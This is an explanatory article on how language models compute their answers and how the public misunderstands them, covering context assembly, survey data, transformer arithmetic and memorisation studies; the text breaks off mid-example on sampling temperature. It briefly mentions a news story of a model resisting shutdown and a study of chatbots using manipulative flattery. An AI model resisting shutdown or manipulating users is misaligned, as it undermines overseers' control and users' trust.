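# How language models compute their answers, and why the public misjudges it

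## The simple account and what it leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built around language models. Most people who use them never see the calculation, so they rely on whatever picture they have of it when deciding how far to trust an answer, what to tell the chatbot about themselves, and what to make of a news story in which a model resisted its own shutdown.

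If someone asks ChatGPT "What should I have for lunch?", it may suggest a Thai curry even though the question doesn't mention Thai food. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* uses this question as an example, explaining that if the user once mentioned liking Thai food in another chat, ChatGPT may take that into account.

The simple account is that the model calculated a response from the information it received. This is correct, but it leaves out that the information included a fact about the user that the user had not typed that day, and that the calculation used numbers set long before, during training.

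### The calculation as a function

In mathematical notation the simple account is short:

P(next token | context, weights)

The vertical bar means "given". The whole expression stands for the probability of each possible next token, given the context and the weights.

A token is the unit of text the model works with. It can be a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as examples of fragments that may each be a token. Using fragments lets a model with a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, also handle rare and compound words.

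A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) defines a language model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a long row of probabilities. According to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given the five tokens "The capital of Germany is" should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" (the capital of the former West Germany) and an even lower one to "Paris".

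One run of this calculation, from the context to the full row of probabilities, is a forward pass. It yields no sentence, only the numbers from which other software picks a single token, usually with some chance involved (this step is sampling). The software adds that token to the text and the calculation runs again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the steps. If "Berlin" had a probability of 0.9, and a full stop after "Berlin" had a probability of 0.5, then "Berlin" with a full stop would have 0.45. (The figures are invented; the multiplication is the real rule.)

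A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies, and *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) already put their count in the hundreds of billions. Programmers do not choose the weights one by one; training sets them by adjusting them repeatedly over a vast body of text. Conversations after training do not alter them, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) starts its description from this separation between training and use. Two people who put the same question to the same model therefore get answers computed with the same weights. Their answers can still differ because of the context and random sampling.

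The context is all the text the model receives for one calculation. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the maximum number of tokens in the context as a fixed property of the model, and any text beyond that maximum does not affect the calculation.

Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wrote the best-known verbal statement of the simple account. Suppose a user enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model returns "Neil Armstrong". The user has asked about the Moon, but on Shanahan's description the model computes which words are likely to follow the prompt, given how words are distributed in the public body of English text. He describes "Twinkle twinkle" (the model returns "little star") and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring (the Shire) in the same way. The difference between a fact about the world, a scrap of nursery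 rhyme and a fact about a novel matters a great deal to the person asking, but the function has the same form in all three cases.

### The model and the product around it

People say "ChatGPT" or "the AI" to mean either the model, which is the bare function above, or the deployed system, which combines the model with the instructions, search, stored notes, tools and filters that make up a product. Shanahan insisted on keeping the two apart because a bare model only continues text, and text in which an answer directly follows a question, with nothing to show that two people are talking, is not especially common. Film scripts and plays are common, so the software around an early chatbot put a hidden script in front of the user's question. The script described a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and included a couple of sample exchanges. The user's question became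 the next line, and the most likely continuation was then an answer.

The method has since become more regular. OpenAI's technical guide for its gpt-oss models describes a format called "harmony", in which special markers show where each message begins, who it comes from and where it ends. OpenAI trained the models on this format and warns that they will not work correctly without it. The model still receives one continuous sequence of tokens, as in Shanahan's example.

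The same weights can give quite different results depending on what the product does around the model. Lin cites a test on a question set called FreshQA, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gained 32.6 to 49.0% in factual accuracy when the software fetched relevant documents and placed them in the context. The model is old by now, but the comparison is fair because the weights were the same with and without the documents.

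The product can also change an answer after the model has produced it. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model whose Chinese developer released the weights for anyone to download. In the developer's own app, filters on the server check both questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Part of the censorship is in the weights, so the downloaded model also avoids some of these subjects. A user who gets a refusal in the app cannot tell whether the filters or the model produced it.

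### What the context contains

In a real product, the text a user types is often a small part of the model's input, though users tend to think of it as the whole. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* includes system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the things developers have to manage in the input, and it treats choosing what to include as a separate engineering discipline.

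The harmony guide shows such a context in full. The user's question, "What is the weather like in SF?", comes after two other messages. The first identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the date its training text runs up to and today's date, and sets how much working the model should write out before answering. The second, from the application's developer, instructs the model to use a friendly tone and describes three available functions: one finds the user's location, one gets the weather in a single place, and one gets it for a list of places.

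The model first outputs a line of working, to the effect that it needs the weather function, and then a request in a fixed format with "San Francisco" filled in. Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the function and gets back the result that it is sunny and the temperature is 20. The software then sends everything to the model again, with the working, the request and the result added at the end. The model uses this longer text to calculate the reply that the user sees, which contains weather information from a program the user has never heard of.

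Earlier turns of the conversation reach the model the same way. In another of the guide's examples, the user asks for 2 + 2 and then types "What about 9 / 2?" The follow-up makes sense only because the software resends the first question and its answer with it. OpenAI advises developers to leave out the working behind the first answer once that answer is complete. The model then computes its second reply without that working, even if the product displayed it to the user.

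The context also contains instructions from the company that runs the product. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of its documentation, confirms that every conversation in the Claude apps begins with such instructions, which supply recent information and encourage certain behaviour. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which is used in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is on. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog that the published material also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. Anyone outside the company trying to explain a particular answer from Claude is therefore likely to have only part of the input.

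Search results and notes about the user are further sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the plan and region. *Dreaming*, a 2026 OpenAI announcement, describes a background process that compiles notes from a user's conversations without any request.

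The announcement shows pairs of answers to identical questions. In one pair, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without stored notes, the reply is a general shopping list that leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With the notes, the reply names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, and recommends a particular trigger for one of the flashes. OpenAI picked these examples to promote a feature, so they don't show how often the notes improve an answer, but they do show how much an answer can depend on text that the user cannot see in the chat.

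### Weights, context and storage

Everyday talk has one word, "memory", for what a chatbot seems to know. Lin separates three things that the word runs together.

The information in a model's weights is a lossy compression of its training text, and it is the same for every user. For example, a model can state from its weights alone, without a search or notes, that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon.

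A language model can use information in its context for the current calculation, but that information has no effect once it leaves the context. Examples include the temperature in San Francisco and the sum that came before "What about 9 / 2?"

External storage keeps information outside the model, in the product's files and databases. A user's preference for Thai food, for example, stays there from one lunch to the next. It can affect an answer only when software copies it into the model's context.

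Willison describes a case that shows the difference between weights and context. The system prompt for Claude 4.6 included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this line, the model would generate text denying that Trump was president, because its training text ended too early and contained a lot about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic could not quickly change the information in the weights, so it added the line to the context. It removed the line for version 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

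Users who mix up these places may overestimate or underestimate what is kept from a chat. The weights stay fixed during a chat, although some users think the model learns from each one as it happens. The product may still be keeping notes, although others have heard that models are "stateless" and think nothing is kept. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's saved memories are separate from the chat history, so a memory may remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. Chats can also affect the weights later. If the owner of a personal account has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use their chats in a later round of training to improve its models.

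Information in the context may still not affect the answer as it should. Anthropic reports that every model recalls details less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more than others. Long tasks also reach the limit on context length. When this happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software has the model summarise the conversation so far and continue from the summary and the five most recently used files. An instruction the user gave two hours earlier may then be reduced to a phrase in the summary or lost entirely.

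### Four open questions

The simple account is still true. Lin agrees that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism, and objects only when people treat it as a complete description of what the systems are or can do. The formula includes a context and a set of weights but doesn't specify what they contain, and it leaves four questions open.

A model's answer can be wrong because of the information it received. In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a user at home in California asks for take-out that is still open and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore, because the input still included an old note about a trip.

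The formula does not specify what calculation turns that information into an answer. It would be the same for a network that merely counted word sequences and for one that had built up something like a map of the world. It therefore cannot show whether Shanahan was right to argue that the internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

Shanahan held that training a model of human text to be helpful or polite changes it only slightly. Lin holds that this training rewrites the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skill, and so produces a system that behaves differently.

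The simple account doesn't explain in what sense the result is a choice. OpenAI's own guide uses the word "decide" for the model's call to the weather function, and that word could be convenient shorthand or could describe something the calculation does.

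## What people think a chatbot does with a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", the option closest to a simple account of how language models work. Another 21% thought the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

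The two organisations' own analysis focused on attitudes to AI. They also released the full dataset, which the education scholar Punya Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to work out what people believed about the mechanism. The percentages here are Mishra's.

Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots "write and answer questions with text", but far fewer knew how the systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the best answer, that AI "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

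College graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer the question about learning correctly. Using chatbots made no visible difference to answers about what happens when someone asks a question. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database. Among all respondents, 39% answered the learning question correctly and 28% chose the next-word answer, so at least 11% must have answered the learning question correctly without choosing the next-word answer. They may imagine a system that first reads many books and then searches through them.

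The survey also asked about "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's invented facts. Of the respondents, 51% knew what it meant, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Slightly fewer users than non-users knew the term (49% against 52%), but a gap that small could easily be chance.

Mishra worries most about the belief that a chatbot looks up answers in a database, because people who think it retrieves verified facts are likely to trust it too much. That is plausible, but Mishra does not report whether the people who chose the database answer were more trusting. The link may be weak, since only 25.6% of Americans in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) indicated that generative AI systems can distinguish true from false. If both surveys are roughly right,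 many people believe a chatbot uses a database but do not believe it can tell which entries are true.

### How much the scores can bear

The four shares in the Searchlight question add up to 100%, so none of the responses were counted as "don't know". People with no idea presumably had to pick an answer, and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, uncomfortably close to 28%.

Most respondents had some idea of what a chatbot does, though, even if only enough to rule out the human ghostwriter. Someone guessing blindly would pick that option a quarter of the time, and only 6% of respondents picked it, so blind guessers can make up at most about 24% of the sample.

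The comparison with regular users is also less precise than the whole-sample results, which have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. If regular users are the roughly 30% of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, their margin is nearer 6 points, so the survey can rule out a large advantage for them but not a small one.

A larger survey, reported in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, compares what people think they know about AI with what they get right. Researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 for the latest wave of the National AI Opinion Monitor. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents got an average of 48% correct. Among daily users, 82% said they understood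 the basics, and the average score was 49%.

Daily users are 27% of the sample, which implies that only about half of the other respondents claimed to understand the basics. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, concludes that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". However, the survey compares different people at one time, so it may also be that people who are already comfortable with AI become daily users.

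A score of 48% on accurate-or-inaccurate questions is close to what coin-tossing would produce, but its meaning depends on whether respondents could answer "not sure". The university's announcement omits this detail and the statements themselves. In the monitor's 2024 wave, respondents could choose "not sure". That wave used eight statements, three true and five false, as Schumann reported for Rutgers in February 2025. The researchers counted correct answers and classed the 23% of respondents with five or more as having high knowledge. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get at least five right about 36% of the time. Respondents reached that score less often, most likely because many of them chose "not sure", which never earns a point.

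If the 2026 test worked the same way, a score of 48% is better than it looks. A person who gets six statements right and marks the other six "not sure" scores 50%, but so, on average, does a person who knows nothing and guesses every time. The small difference between daily users and everyone else is more informative, because both groups took the same test. But confident people may choose "not sure" less often and gain more points by luck, in which case the true difference in knowledge would be even smaller.

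The sample is also limited because an online survey company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region instead of drawing people at random. The researchers reweighted the results on these and other characteristics, including internet use, but weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes people join online panels.

Self-ratings also depend on the wording, since it is easier to claim to understand "the basics" than to know a lot. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they felt they knew about AI, 45% answered "a great deal" or "a good amount", down slightly from 47% a year earlier.

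Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about topics other than how people think chatbots work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers more than 30 countries, but its chapter on public opinion deals with sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) reports that 49.5% of respondents rated their knowledge of AI as low or non-existent and 20.9% as advanced or expert. These are again self-ratings, which don't show what mechanism people had in mind.

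*Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports how pupils described, in their own words, what AI means and how it works. It sorts their misconceptions into three groups: AI as something non-technological, AI as something like a person, and AI as a machine with knowledge installed in advance. Seeing AI as something like a person was the most common. The pupils were children writing about AI in general, so the result does not carry over to American adults using chatbots.

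The Searchlight question offered a database, a word-guesser, a script and a hidden human as answers, but not a machine that thinks the question over, so respondents who believed that could not choose it. The 45% is therefore the share who preferred the database to the other three options, and an open-ended question might have produced a different most common answer.

### When a chatbot really does look things up

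Many people who chose the database had probably seen a chatbot search the web. Searching for information is among the top uses of chatbots in the United States, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and many products now list links with the answer.

Such a product works like the weather example, with a search engine in place of the weather program, so it does look something up. But the search returns documents, not "the exact answer", and the model still generates the reply token by token. A reply can link to a good page and still misstate what the page says.

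Fetching documents can help a great deal. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that finds scientific papers and combines their contents. On a set of questions about the scientific literature, its precision was 85.2%, against 73.8% for experts with doctoral-level training, who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. "It looks things up" fairly describes much of what PaperQA2 does, but it poorly describes a chatbot with search turned off. The survey question did not distinguish between the two.

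Other "wrong" answers contain some truth. People write example questions and answers for the later stage of training, but these are used to adjust the model's weights and are not kept as a stock of replies. Developers also write rules in the instructions that precede a conversation. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Someone thinking of the developers' instructions could reasonably agree, though nobody tells the model which sentence to write.

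The "right" answers are also simplifications. The answer about reading huge amounts of text describes pretraining but leaves out everything after it. "Guessing what words should come next" describes the forward pass and sampling but omits the context, which may include the search results that the respondent had in mind. Someone who knew all this might take longer to choose an answer than someone who had only heard the phrase "next-word prediction".

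### Explanations in users' own words

Interviews can reveal beliefs that multiple-choice questions miss, but they don't show how common those beliefs are. Much of this research concerns folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a system and decide how to treat it.

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States for its *Action, Ease & Personalization*. All of them used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They shared their screens and explained what they were doing, and CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes their explanations.

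Many interviewees spoke of what the chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". Some plainly meant this as shorthand, but others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and therefore that its answer reflected them accurately. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. An American thought they could not be biased because they "don't have an opinion". Whether they pictured the chatbot as a library or a reader, most interviewees took links as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

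Participants checked an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with legal rights. They often did this by asking a second chatbot. One person who had asked about college football noticed that the chatbot had given last year's schedule, but only because they already followed the sport. Only one of the 53 participants wondered how much of an answer came from each source, and suggested that a 70% weighting towards Fox News over CNN should be closer to even.

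These users corrected the chatbot's errors and kept using it, though they were less patient with newspapers. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, found something similar in 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of every kind of completed task. This is a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that seeing a mistake does not necessarily help users understand what produced it.

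How people interpret a chatbot's mistake seems to depend on what they already know. Ammari and colleagues cite research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical output from ChatGPT. People with a computing background or long experience of language models treated the nonsense as an error and continued. Novices treated it as something the model had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

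For *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) held two focus groups with 24 German university students about errors in chatbots' political answers. The students blamed the errors on technical limits or the user's own mistakes. They also thought chatbots had superhuman powers of persuasion and expected wrong answers to change other people's beliefs directly. Most had never used a chatbot for political information and avoided doing so because of these expected dangers, so they had no experience to check their expectations against. Knor describes the analysis from this pilot study as preliminary.

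In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted faked authority and invasions of privacy, but often took flattery and politeness to be the way chatbots normally talk. They variously blamed the company, the user or the model itself.

CNTI corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots answer from "patterns and algorithms" and not from reasoning. Chatbots do answer from patterns and algorithms, but this does not rule out reasoning. People who know much more about the technology than the interviewees did often make the same inference.

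### Six misconceptions, including the experts'

Lin uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, regardless of the speaker's education, so a researcher can hold a technical account and a folk theory at once. Many of the slogans Lin collects began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, came from a critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of humanlike text. It became a folk theory when people reused it as a complete account of what the systems are. Lin sorts such claims into six misconceptions and says what is right about each before explaining where it goes wrong. Lin argues conceptually, with examples, and does not measure how many people hold each belief.

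The slogan "just autocomplete" describes the mechanism correctly but understates what a finished product can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This compares different systems, so it is weaker evidence than the FreshQA test, in which the model stayed the same.

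Training makes common patterns likely, as the slogan "the average of the internet" suggests, but a model learns different probabilities for every context, so it has no single average answer to return. Lin attributes bland output mainly to product choices, such as sampling settings that favour the most likely words and training that rewards safe phrasing. Models can also contribute to unusual results when other software scores their proposals. AlphaEvolve, which works this way, tackled 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. In ordinary use, though, there is some evidence for the slogan. Lin cites an experiment in which readers judged individual stories written with a model's help to be more creative, but the stories as a group grew more alike.

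The belief that a model "just memorises its training data" is the expert's version of the database belief. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones and boilerplate, which creates problems for privacy and copyright. Most output, though, recombines patterns from many sources. Lin sees the database belief behind the policies of two scientific publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which warn authors about large chunks of copied text. Lin thinks uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments are the more common danger, and a search for matching text would miss both.

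Some people think a chatbot remembers everything about them, and others think it remembers nothing. The first belief is true of the product's stored notes, and the second is true of the model's weights. Lin's example of the confusion is an American Psychological Association policy, which warns that the organisation running a generative AI will likely have access to whatever an author enters. Lin objects that products differ in what they log, how long they keep it and whether they train on it, so authors need to ask about the particular product.

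**"Safety training is a filter on a neutral core."** Safety training is not a removable filter, though such filters do exist, as in DeepSeek's app, and pretraining text was never neutral. Independent groups did, however, reduce refusals in the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 model by training it further on factual answers to questions it had avoided, and the resulting versions kept their reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial part of what the model had learned, but that others could partly edit it.

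**Some people believe a chatbot thinks like a human, and others believe it understands nothing.** The first group infers beliefs and wishes from fluent text, while the second takes next-token prediction as proof that a model has no understanding of any kind. Both views have some basis, since models perform many demanding tasks but lack bodies and lasting experience. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science take the second view when they tell authors that models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking". Lin recommends naming the task and asking how reliably a system performs it.

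The humanlike picture of chatbots has also appeared in a legal dispute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

Lin is not entirely consistent about the last misconception. Lin bases the taxonomy on a description of language models as having no unified beliefs, intentions or consciousness, but in the conclusion leaves open whether they understand, reason or possess agency. The second position is better supported, because Lin gives good reasons to treat fluent text as weak evidence of beliefs and intentions but no test that would rule them out.

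## From the text given to the next word, and from words to actions

Nearly all current language models use a transformer, a type of neural network, to turn a text such as "The capital of Germany is" into a probability for each possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. Designers have since changed many details but kept the main steps.

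Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, is well behind today's best models, but it is a convenient example because its developer, Meta, published its dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Companies seldom publish the dimensions of the models behind their paid chatbots.

### Text becomes numbers

Before the network processes any text, separate software splits it into tokens. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the designers want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Their vocabulary for English and German had about 37,000 tokens. Llama 3's has 128,000, and in a sample of English text each token covered 3.94 characters on average.

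Every token has a number, which picks out one row of a large table. In Llama 3 70B, each row is a vector, or list, of 8,192 numbers, and the table contains about a billion weights. The spelling of a word is lost at this point, because the network receives the row for "Berlin" rather than its six letters.

The network also needs information about the order of the tokens, because the attention step described below does not account for order by itself. Vaswani and colleagues added a different pattern of sine and cosine values to the vector at each position. Llama 3 uses another method.

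So far, the row for "is" would be the same in any sentence. The layers that follow change it based on the other words in the context. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions, then applies a feed-forward step to each position separately.

### Attention

For every position, the network multiplies the vector by three different tables of weights. The results are three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the closer the match, the more of the other position's value it brings in. As a formula:

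Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, stacked into tables. The small T means K's rows become columns, which lets a single multiplication compare every query with every key. The number of entries in each key is d. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

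Suppose the token "is" has the query (2, 0), and the keys are (2, 0) for "Germany", (0, 2) for "The" and (1, 1) for "capital". These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other tokens. The network compares the query with each key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. This gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 for "Germany", 0 for "The" and 2 for "capital".

Here d is 2, so the network divides each result by √2, or about 1.41, which leaves 2.83, 0 and 1.41. Raising e to these powers gives 16.9, 1 and 4.1, which add up to 22.0. Dividing each by the total gives shares of about 0.77 for "Germany", 0.05 for "The" and 0.19 for "capital" (they add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding).

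The network then averages the values, using the shares as weights. If the values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the result would be about (8.6, 1.4), which is mostly the value of "Germany". The operation called "attention" is this weighted average, though the word may suggest a mind concentrating on something.

Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because longer keys tend to produce larger scores. Large scores make softmax put almost all the attention on one position, which leaves very little signal for adjusting the weights during training. In the small example, leaving out the division would raise the share of "Germany" from 0.77 to 0.87. The effect is much greater in Llama 3 70B, whose keys have 128 entries.

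Researchers call these shares "attention weights". The network calculates them afresh for every context, unlike the weights set by training, which stay fixed. This is how the words a model connects can vary from sentence to sentence.

Each layer of Llama 3 70B runs 64 such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own tables for making queries. The model has 80 layers, so it has 5,120 heads in total. Vaswani and colleagues saw heads in their translation model doing clearly different jobs, and many seemed to respond to the grammar or meaning of a sentence. In a language model, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, because the software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero.

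### Feed-forward layers and the final scores

The feed-forward step in the 2017 network has this formula:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, and the other letters on the right-hand side stand for weights. W₁ works like a set of detectors. Each detector is a pattern of numbers, and multiplying it by x gives a score for how well x matches it. The "max(0, …)" turns negative scores into zero. Each detector with a positive score then adds its row of W₂, multiplied by that score, to the result.

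Suppose the input is (3, 1), the two detectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and b₁ and b₂ are zero. The detector (1, 0) scores 3. The detector (−1, 1) scores −2, which the cut-off at zero changes to 0. The output is three times the row that belongs to (1, 0), with nothing from the other row. Without the cut-off, multiplying by W₁ and then W₂ would be the same as multiplying by a single matrix, and the step could not respond to one pattern while ignoring another.

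The network adds the results of both steps to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Llama 3 70B does this in 80 layers, each with its own weights. After the last layer, the vector that started as the row for "is" contains information from the whole sentence.

The network then multiplies this final vector by one more table of weights to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which completes the forward pass.

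### How much arithmetic this takes

For each token it processes, the network uses each weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this rule of thumb, and *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses it to estimate the cost of running models. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so one with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token. A 300-token answer takes about 42 trillion operations, not counting those needed to process the question.

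Attention adds to this count because the network compares each new token with the ones before it. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a context of 1,000 tokens would add about 1.3 billion operations per token for Llama 3 70B, or 1%. At 128,000 tokens, the longest context the model accepts, attention would add about 168 billion, more than the number of operations done with the weights.

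Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how the router scores the experts for each token, selects the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. Mixtral 8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. It therefore performs closer to 26 billion operations per token than to the 94 billion it would need if it used all its weights.

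### Why this is neither a database nor a script

None of the steps above retrieves a finished answer, and there are far too many possible questions for anyone to have stored an answer to each. Yet in the Searchlight survey, 45% of Americans chose the database explanation and 21% chose the script. In both explanations, the answer exists before anyone asks the question.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²⁵ different sequences of five tokens. Llama 3's training text had about 15 trillion tokens, so even if no five-token sequence in it occurred twice, it contained fewer than one in two trillion of the possible sequences. Most of the rest are gibberish, but real contexts often run to thousands of tokens, and very few of those were in the training text, so the network has to calculate probabilities for new contexts.

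The weights also have too little room to store the training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise it. They stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. If that limit holds for Llama 3 70B, its weights can store about 32 gigabytes. Its training text, at 3.94 characters per token and one byte per character, is about 59,000 gigabytes.

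This comparison is rough. The largest model Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights, and the figure of 3.94 characters comes from English text only. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts such estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight. But even at 4 bits, and if the training text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, less than 1% of it would fit in the model's weights.

A database also differs from a language model when it has no answer. If someone looks up the capital of Velmora, a country invented for this example, a database returns nothing. A language model can't return an empty result in this way, because softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 100%. A well-trained model may give most of the probability to words explaining that it knows of no such country, but it calculates that reply in the same way as any other. If training has not made such a reply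 likely, the most probable continuation may be a plausible name for a city.

### What the lookup idea gets right

The forward pass starts with a lookup, in which the model uses each token's number to select a row of the table. That row is a vector for one token, not a fact about Germany.

The feed-forward layers are more like a store of associations. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a small model with 16 layers and 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 4,096 detectors. They picked ten at random from each layer and collected the 25 training passages that scored highest on each detector.

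Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every detector. A detector in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Detectors in the lower layers tended to respond to particular words, and those in the upper layers to topics.

The outputs of some detectors also favoured the word that came next. Geva and colleagues compared the token each detector's output favoured most with the token that followed in the detector's highest-scoring passage. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

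The network made its prediction by adding up partial matches from hundreds of detectors, whereas a database returns the record that matches the request. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the detectors in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single detector.

The model was tiny by current standards, and people can be too quick to see patterns in 25 passages. But researchers still use this description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the feed-forward layer as a module that retrieves knowledge, though it calls this just one possible interpretation.

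Memorised passages are the best evidence for the lookup idea. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. At points along the whole length of each book, they gave a model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

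That threshold is harder to reach than it sounds, because all 50 tokens must match exactly. If each token had a probability of 90%, the whole passage would have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A model rarely assigns probabilities this high to text it has not memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a version of the same Meta model, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. The researchers got it to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from just the first few words. The text was in the model's weights, not in a stored file, and the ordinary calculation reproduced it one token at a time.

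Cooper and colleagues address a legal dispute in which each side relies on one of these simplified views. Authors suing AI companies describe models as giant copying machines, while the companies say models contain only statistical correlations. The tests support the authors' description for some books in some models and the companies' description for most of the rest. They cover only models that continue a text, not chatbots, so they don't show how often a chatbot user would receive a copied page.

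A product's web search is also a real lookup, but it happens outside the model.

### From probabilities to a word

The simplest rule for picking the next token, called greedy decoding, is to take the most probable one every time. In principle, the same context then always produces the same text. Most chatbots instead use some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax:

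probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(s / T) over all tokens)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp means e raised to a power. Suppose that only three tokens are in play after "The capital of Germany is", and that their scores are 6, 3 and 2. (Again, the scores are invented.)

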